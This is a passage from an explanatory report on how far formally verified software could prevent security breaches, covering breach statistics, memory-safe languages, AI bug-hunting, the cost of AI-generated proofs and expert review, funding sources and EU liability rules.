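MITRE's 182 flaws were also recent, while attackers often use old ones. Verizon examined the 991 flaws in CISA's catalogue for which it could detect attacks over a year. Attackers used nearly half of them almost daily, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024. These older flaws may be a different mix of types from MITRE's.

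The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw also varies by industry. It was 20% in healthcare and 42% in retail. If those flaws followed MITRE's mix, verifying software against full specifications would prevent 15–20% of breaches in healthcare and 32–42% in retail.

Counting flaws that attackers exploit later in a breach would barely change the share. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw and 32% involved it at some stage. By contrast, credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some stage in 39%.

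### Breaches in which the code worked as written

Proofs might also prevent some of the breaches that involve no coding error. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) attributes four incidents from spring 2026 to failed trust assumptions rather than coding errors.

- Attackers reached the hosting company Vercel through an outside AI tool that had too much access.
- The password manager Bitwarden shipped a backdoor that came from a compromised component.
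- On the app-building site Lovable, any user could read any other user's project.
- The financial service KelpDAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised the single outside verifier it relied on and had it sign a forged message.

The company, which sells verification, concludes that writing a specification would have exposed these assumptions. This is most convincing for Lovable, where a one-line policy that users can see only their own projects would have made the proof fail. For KelpDAO, an attempt to prove that no single compromised verifier could release money would have failed and exposed the design, but someone would have had to think of checking that property.

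A proof about Bitwarden's source code would not have helped, because the backdoor came from outside that code. Proof-carrying code could have helped if the policy for the compromised component had forbidden what the backdoor did. At Vercel, the remedy was a decision to reduce the tool's permissions.

Proofs can also cover permissions and settings. Runtime Verification notes that Amazon's cloud division uses automated reasoning on its storage service, S3. A checker can prove, for example, that no combination of a customer's rules makes a private folder public, but someone still has to say which folders are private. Verizon says cloud permissions are so fine-grained that it is almost impossible to decide which are excessive under normal time pressure.

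Attacks that use stolen credentials are harder to prevent with verified software. In one campaign, attackers took access tokens from Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft, and used them to copy customers' data out of Salesforce. A token works like a password for programs, and Salesforce's software correctly accepted these because they were valid. A stricter policy could have limited how much data each token gave access to, which would have reduced the damage without stopping the theft.

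### Memory-safe languages and isolation

Programmers can get most of the benefit in the estimate's first row by using a memory-safe language such as Rust, without writing any proofs.

Android is the best evidence that memory-safe languages work at scale. Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, from 76% in 2019, mainly because it wrote new code in these languages, while leaving most of the old code in place. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. The historical rate in its C and C++ code was about a thousand per million lines. Only a small part of this difference could be because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its bugs.

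Whether proofs are worth the extra effort therefore depends mostly on what they prevent beyond memory errors. In the estimate, the other generic properties add another 10 to 13 percentage points. But easier methods can also prevent some of these attacks. For example, database libraries let programmers send the query and the user's text separately, so that the text can't change the query. Programmers have to do this every time, though, and a proof would show that they had.

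Isolation limits the damage a flaw can cause but doesn't remove the flaw. A browser can run each website's code in a separate process with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over that process needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. This works even for code that nobody can specify. But an isolated component still has the access its job requires, so an attacker who controls a billing site's database program can read every invoice without escaping the isolation.

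Isolation is well suited to formal proof because the code that separates the components is small and has a clear specification. The verified core of the KVM hypervisor and the seL4 kernel on the helicopter both use this approach. Proving that code correct can limit the damage from flaws in millions of lines of unverified code, which gives much more protection for the effort than proving those lines one by one.

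### Does AI bug-hunting make proof necessary or redundant?

In 2026, AI models began to find serious flaws in mature code that experts had reviewed for decades. Runtime Verification reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic presented a simple script with which a model had found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, which is further evidence of this change.

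Galois argues for proofs because patching can't keep up with attackers. It cites an attempted intrusion into the water system of the Monterrey area in Mexico, in which attackers used Claude and GPT models. Data on patching support its view. In 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws from CISA's catalogue on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and a full fix took a median of 43 days. In every year Verizon examined, 60% to 70% of cases were still open a week after detection.

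Developers are also slow to fix flaws. Companies with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the most common groups. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, argues that AI-generated bug reports now arrive faster than people can assess them, and that the backlog has forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for the download tool cURL.

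The opposite view is that the same models make much of this proof work unnecessary. A program has a finite number of exploitable bugs. If its developers search it with the best models before each release and fix what they find, the remaining bugs may take attackers more effort to find than they are worth. This works on old C code today and doesn't require a formal specification or a translation into another language. AI can also assess bug reports and write fixes, which would reduce the backlog that CIS describes.

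Settling the disagreement requires knowing how many bugs remain after a search, which can't be determined from the number found. Developers could estimate it by having two models search the same code separately. Suppose one finds 100 bugs, the other finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. The second model found 60% of the first model's bugs. If it also found about 60% of all the bugs, the total is 80 / 0.6, or about 133. Together the models found 120, so about 13 remain. But this method assumes that the searches are independent. Models with similar training probably miss similar bugs, in which case more bugs remain than the method estimates.

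For an ordinary application, a dozen well-hidden bugs may be an acceptable risk, and writing it in a memory-safe language and hunting for bugs will often be a better use of money than verifying it. But one remaining bug in a hypervisor that separates thousands of customers could expose them all, so a proof is worth much more there than a long search that found no bugs.

The specification gap also limits bug-hunting. A model can detect a crash without a specification, but to detect that accountants can see too many invoices, it needs information about which ones they should see.

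### Attackers move to what remains

Removing the flaws behind 17% of breaches might not reduce breaches by 17%, because attackers will often try another route. Suppose a criminal expects to earn $100,000 from attacking a company. Exploiting a memory error would cost $5,000, and deceiving the help desk would cost $8,000. If verification removes the memory error, the criminal can deceive the help desk instead. He spends $3,000 more, and the company still loses its data. The attack stops only if every remaining route costs more than the criminal expects to gain.

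The adjustment is simple arithmetic:

```
net reduction = share blocked × (1 − share of blocked attackers who succeed another way)
```

If half of the blocked attackers get in by another route, the share of attacks prevented falls from 17% to 8.5%. Nobody has measured how many do, and the fraction probably differs greatly between criminals and spies.

Verizon's data show attackers adapting in this way. As defenders got better at detecting Cobalt Strike, a popular hacking tool, attackers shifted from it toward remote-desktop programs and VPNs, which employees also use. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), people have become better at spotting phishing emails, and attackers have turned to text messages and phone calls. In simulations, their typical success rate was 40% higher than email's.

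AI may also make it easier to break in by other routes, such as phishing. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models. When these attackers sought help getting into a system, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. The help with phishing has had little visible effect so far, since phishing's share of first steps in attacks has barely changed in several years.

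Attackers can rarely replace software flaws completely with other methods, though. A criminal group with one exploitable flaw can attack thousands of organisations automatically, while deceiving a help desk takes a separate conversation with each victim. Fewer exploitable flaws would therefore hurt groups that depend on attacking many victims. A state that wants one particular target could switch to deception more easily, because it has only one organisation to deceive. Espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, so verified software alone would probably protect a power company less than the estimate suggests.

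## How much code is there, and how far would money and expert time go?

The estimates of preventable breaches assumed that every program in use had a proof. Nobody knows how many lines of code those programs contain, but the total matters less than it seems because a small part of the world's software runs on most of its computers.

### Estimates of the world's code

In 2017 the market-research firm Cybersecurity Ventures estimated that programmers write 111 billion new lines of code a year. Such estimates usually multiply the number of programmers by an assumed number of lines per programmer. With 20 million programmers, 111 billion lines comes to about 5,500 each. Definitions of a programmer vary between surveys, and much new code replaces old code or never reaches a user. AI agents now write code too, which makes the number of programmers an even worse guide to how much code is written.

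Estimates of how much COBOL is in use differ by a factor of four. Reuters reported 220 billion lines in 2017, close to the 200 billion that the research firm Gartner had estimated 20 years earlier. In 2022 Micro Focus, which sold COBOL tools, put the total at 775 to 850 billion, though the amount of COBOL surely did not quadruple in five years. The company extrapolated from a survey it had commissioned of about 1,100 IT professionals. Few of them can have counted their employer's code, and answers from a handful of large banks could change the result.

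Open-source code is public, so people can collect it. The Software Heritage archive holds more than 20 billion different source files from over 300 million projects. It stores identical files once, but a file edited ten times can count as up to eleven files. The archive also includes homework and abandoned experiments, so its size is a poor measure of how much open-source code is in use.

Counts of a single codebase are more reliable. Google's engineers reported about two billion lines in the company's shared repository in 2015. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports that a development version of Linux from June 2026 had 43.2 million lines, or about 32.4 million without comments and blank lines. About 28.4 million of those are in C, assembly and Rust files, and the rest includes documentation and data. One of the four programs used for the count missed two million lines because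 it did not recognise a file format.

### Why lines are a poor measure

Most of Linux's code is drivers, and any one computer doesn't run most of them because it lacks the hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, many of them generated lists of hardware registers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) puts the code for particular processor families at about 4.5 million lines, but a typical PC needs less than half a million of them.

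By contrast, the database SQLite has about 156,000 lines of C, a fortieth as many as the AMD driver. Every iPhone, every Android phone and the main browsers include it. A proof about SQLite would protect far more people than a proof about most programs a hundred times its size.

The Linux Foundation and Harvard University have tried to find out which open-source packages companies use most. For the third edition of their census, published in 2024, they combined more than 12 million records of packages inside the applications of over 10,000 companies. The records came from firms that scan their customers' code and include packages that an application uses only through other packages. The census mainly covers libraries for building applications, so it can't rank operating systems or browsers.

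The previous edition, from 2022, found that in one dataset 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages. A verification programme could therefore start with a short list of packages and by consulting a small group of developers.

Concentration helps a single application less. A 2019 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found that someone who installs an average package from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, also has to trust 79 others, run by 39 maintainers. Proofs about the ten most popular packages would help many applications, but each application would still contain dozens of unverified packages.

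### A million lines at seL4's rate

The seL4 team's 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, tools included, come to 435 lines per person-year. At the same rate:

| Code | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 156,000 | 360 |
| Any million lines | 1,000,000 | 2,300 |
| Linux, without comments and blank lines | 32.4 million | 74,500 |
| COBOL, by the Micro Focus estimate | 800 billion | 1.8 billion |

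Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people know how to write such proofs. If there are 300, verifying Linux would take them about 250 years, even if it stopped growing. It is growing faster than they could verify it. sk found that the kernel gained about 563,000 lines between versions 7.1 and 7.2-rc1. About 430,000 of those are probably code, and verifying them would take nearly 1,000 person-years. A new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, and in that time 300 people can do less than 60 person-years of work.

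These figures are probably too low for Linux, because the work of verifying a kernel grows faster than its size. On the other hand, they don't account for what the seL4 team learned. Excluding the effort spent building reusable tools, the team verified almost 800 lines per person-year, which would reduce the estimate for Linux to about 41,000 person-years.

### What the Signal proof would cost at market prices

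AI changes where the money for verification goes. When agents write a proof, the costs are computing to find it, computing to recheck it after changes, and expert time to review the part that people have to trust. No published source combines these costs, so the calculation here is original, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

The best price for finding proofs comes from SymCrypt. Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying code from scratch costs "a few dollars per line of Rust code", with large differences between algorithms and models. At $3 a line, verifying the project's 16,700 lines of Rust would cost about $50,000, or 40 cents for each of the roughly 125,000 lines of proof that agents wrote.

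A recent mathematical proof gives an idea of what rechecking would cost. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, Lean's developers had run it through their checker, but they did not disclose the hardware. If they used ten 128-core machines for 24 hours, at $6 an hour each, the check would have cost $1,440, or about $85 per million lines.

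The review estimate assumes that two experts each read every trusted line, at $150 an hour. Reading speed is the least certain input. A study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco found that reviewers missed many more defects when they read faster than roughly 500 lines an hour. Formal specifications need much slower reading, since one wrong symbol can make a theorem meaningless. The table therefore uses speeds of 100, 25 and 5 lines an hour for Signal's 26,000 trusted lines.

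| Cost for a proof the size of Signal's | Amount |
|---|---|
| Finding 6.5 million lines of proof | $2.6 million, once |
| Rechecking all of it | $550 each time, or $200,000 a year if done nightly |
| Review at 100 lines an hour | 520 hours, $78,000 |
| Review at 25 lines an hour | 2,080 hours, $312,000 |
| Review at 5 lines an hour | 10,400 hours, $1.56 million |

Finding the proofs is the largest expense at every reading speed, but that could easily change, because proofs about machine code are repetitive and may cost much less per line than SymCrypt's. Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher, who has since joined &Truth, and colleagues built a tool that finished a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. Three specialists had needed five months for a similar task. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $300,000. The two projects are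 too different for a direct comparison, but if DeepMind's agents had found their proofs for a tenth of $2.6 million, reviewing them at 25 lines an hour would have cost more than finding them.

The slowest reading speed is also hard to reconcile with what DeepMind did. Two readings at five lines an hour would have taken 65 people the whole four weeks, at 40 hours a week each. The team must have been very large, read faster, or read some of the text only once.

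### When review costs more than proof

The balance changes with the length of the specification. Let t be the number of trusted lines per line of code, and s the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour.

```
finding the proof, per line of code:   $3
review, per line of code:              t × 2 × $150 / s
```

Review costs more when t, the ratio of trusted text to code, is greater than s/100, where s is the number of lines reviewed per hour. At 25 lines an hour, the threshold is 0.25. HACL* is below it, with 801 lines of specification for 7,225 lines of C (t = 0.11), while seL4 is above it, with 4,900 lines of abstract specification for 8,700 lines of code (t = 0.56).

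| Review cost per line of code | 100 lines an hour | 25 lines an hour | 5 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification like HACL*'s | $0.33 | $1.33 | $6.65 |
| Specification like seL4's | $1.69 | $6.76 | $33.80 |

Cryptographic code is cheap to review because a short standard describes a lot of code. Reviewing a kernel costs more than finding its proofs, unless the experts read quickly.

At the same prices, finding proofs for all of Linux would cost about $97 million. Review at 25 lines an hour would cost between $43 million and $219 million and take 180 to 910 person-years. At seL4's rate, the whole job would take 74,500 person-years. One of the counting programs that sk used estimates that writing the kernel again would cost $1.47 billion, so on these figures a proof would cost much less.

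Budgeting on that basis would be a mistake. The price of $3 comes from cryptographic code in Rust, while Linux is mostly C with threads and overlapping pointers, and no agent has verified anything like it. The review figure is only a lower limit on the expert time needed, because it covers only reading a specification that already exists. For Linux, somebody would first have to write one and get thousands of developers to agree with it, which could take far longer than reading it.

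Rechecking would also become expensive if developers reran every proof after every change. At SymCrypt's ratio of proof to code, Linux would need about 240 million lines of proof, and one complete check would cost around $20,000. In April 2026, LWN (2026), a Linux news site, counted more than 12,000 changes waiting to go into the next version of the kernel. A complete check after each one would cost about $250 million per version. A nightly check would cost $7.5 million a year, or much less if it skipped proofs that the day's changes didn't affect. These figures don't include the cost of repairing proofs that a change breaks.

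### The supply of experts

Money can buy more computing within days, while training an expert takes years. Suppose again that 300 people are available, each with 1,600 working hours a year. If they did nothing else, they could review about 230 systems the size of Signal's trusted part each year at 25 lines an hour, or 46 at five lines an hour.

The supply of reviewers could grow, because reading a specification takes less skill than writing a proof. But a reviewer also has to know the subject. A cryptographer who can't read Lean would miss errors, as would a Lean expert who knows no cryptography, so each system may need two reviewers working together.

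Experience with older tools suggests that cheaper proofs won't remove every difficulty. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify software in companies and universities. Besides the well-known need for expertise, they named the work of maintaining proofs and automatic tools that they could not control well enough. Proof agents help with expertise and maintenance, but they may make the control problem worse, since the person in charge sees even less of how the proof works.

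Companies will be tempted to save expert time by letting AI write the specifications and then only skimming them. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that this can give developers a false sense of security.

### Who pays for verification now

Most of the new money comes from private investors. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* reports that Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion, when it had about 20 employees. According to Inc. Russia, Harmonic has raised $295 million, and chip makers including Nvidia are testing its product. Including &Truth's $70 million, the three companies have raised at least $565 million, several times the $97 million it would cost to find proofs for Linux at SymCrypt's prices.

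The investors expect a return, so the companies will first seek customers who can pay. The companies also spend part of the money on mathematics and on training models, and they set none of it aside for the libraries at the top of the Linux Foundation's census.

Public money is scarcer but comes with less pressure to make a profit. HS Today's *Developing Formal Methods to Guide Software Engineers Through Designing Proof-Friendly Systems* described DARPA's 42-month PROVERS programme when it started in 2023. The programme pays for tools that let ordinary engineers design software with proofs in mind and spend less time on repairs, and for a red team to attack the results. The British research agency ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. It divides the programme between long-term work on theory and teams that apply today's tools to real problems.

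Philanthropists have mostly supported mathematics. The AI for Math Fund has awarded $18 million to 29 projects, with grants of up to $1 million, according to EIN Presswire's *AI For Math Fund Awards Human Computation Institute $804,540*. Some of the tools will also help with software, because proofs in both fields use Lean. Atlas Computing lists funding, talent and jobs as the three bottlenecks in formal verification. Jobs matter because students have little reason to learn formal verification if few employers want it.

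### Why the market underpays for proofs

Verification has usually made software more expensive. In one project that Atlas Computing cites, verified code cost about twice as much as a comparable unverified system. A company will pay that if it bears the losses from bugs and can recover the cost, but most software companies don't bear those losses. Their licences usually exclude liability for damage, so when an attacker exploits a flaw in a program, the program's users bear most of the harm.

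Buyers could still reward safer products if they could recognise them. Suppose two routers look the same and both are labelled "advanced security", but one costs $50 and the other costs $60 because its maker verified the software. Buyers who can't tell the difference choose the cheaper one, and the careful maker loses money. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970.

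A machine-checked proof is better evidence than a slogan, because an outsider can run the checker and get the same result as the maker. But few buyers can judge whether the theorem is worth having, so standard theorems with familiar names would help. A hospital could then ask for a device "proved memory-safe" and have a laboratory confirm it, without anyone at the hospital reading Lean.

Even buyers who understand proofs have reasons for caution. According to an Inc. Russia article, Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the code with its own tests. The article also reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library and now has to update it conservatively because each audit takes so long.

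Open-source software has a more basic funding problem, because often nobody sells it. Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the web depended on its code. In a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, 60% of open-source maintainers said they were unpaid. A volunteer who receives a free proof from an AI company has to update it as the code changes, or reject useful changes that would break it.

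Proving a shared library correct benefits all its users, whether or not they paid for the proof, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists at Harvard and the University of Toronto estimated in 2024 that the most widely used open-source code would cost about $4 billion to rewrite once, and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own copy. The gap shows how much users together could afford to spend on this code, but none of them is required to pay.

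### Rules that could reward proofs

European law is starting to move some of the cost to manufacturers. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective software. Companies can't use it to recover their own losses from a breach, which limits its effect on business software. The directive exempts open-source code developed outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such code into a product is liable if defects in the code cause harm.

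The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers, from December 2027, to design connected products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The act doesn't require proofs. Manufacturers could use them as evidence, but they can also comply with tests and documents, which cost less. Regulators would create more demand for proofs if they accepted them in place of other evidence, as aviation authorities can under DO-333.

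Governments can also ask for proofs when they buy software. Many use Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, whose highest level requires formal methods in the design. Few products reach that level. In February 2024 the White House recommended memory-safe languages and formal methods to software makers, but a recommendation doesn't fund the work. A contract for a hypervisor or a medical device could specify the property to prove and set aside money for maintaining the proof.

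Companies are most likely to pay without such rules if they write the software, run it and suffer when it fails. Amazon verified the component that isolates its cloud customers from one another because it could lose those customers if the component had a flaw. It can also spread the expense over millions of machines. The maker of a cheap camera has neither reason, and its customers seldom find out that an attacker has been using the camera.
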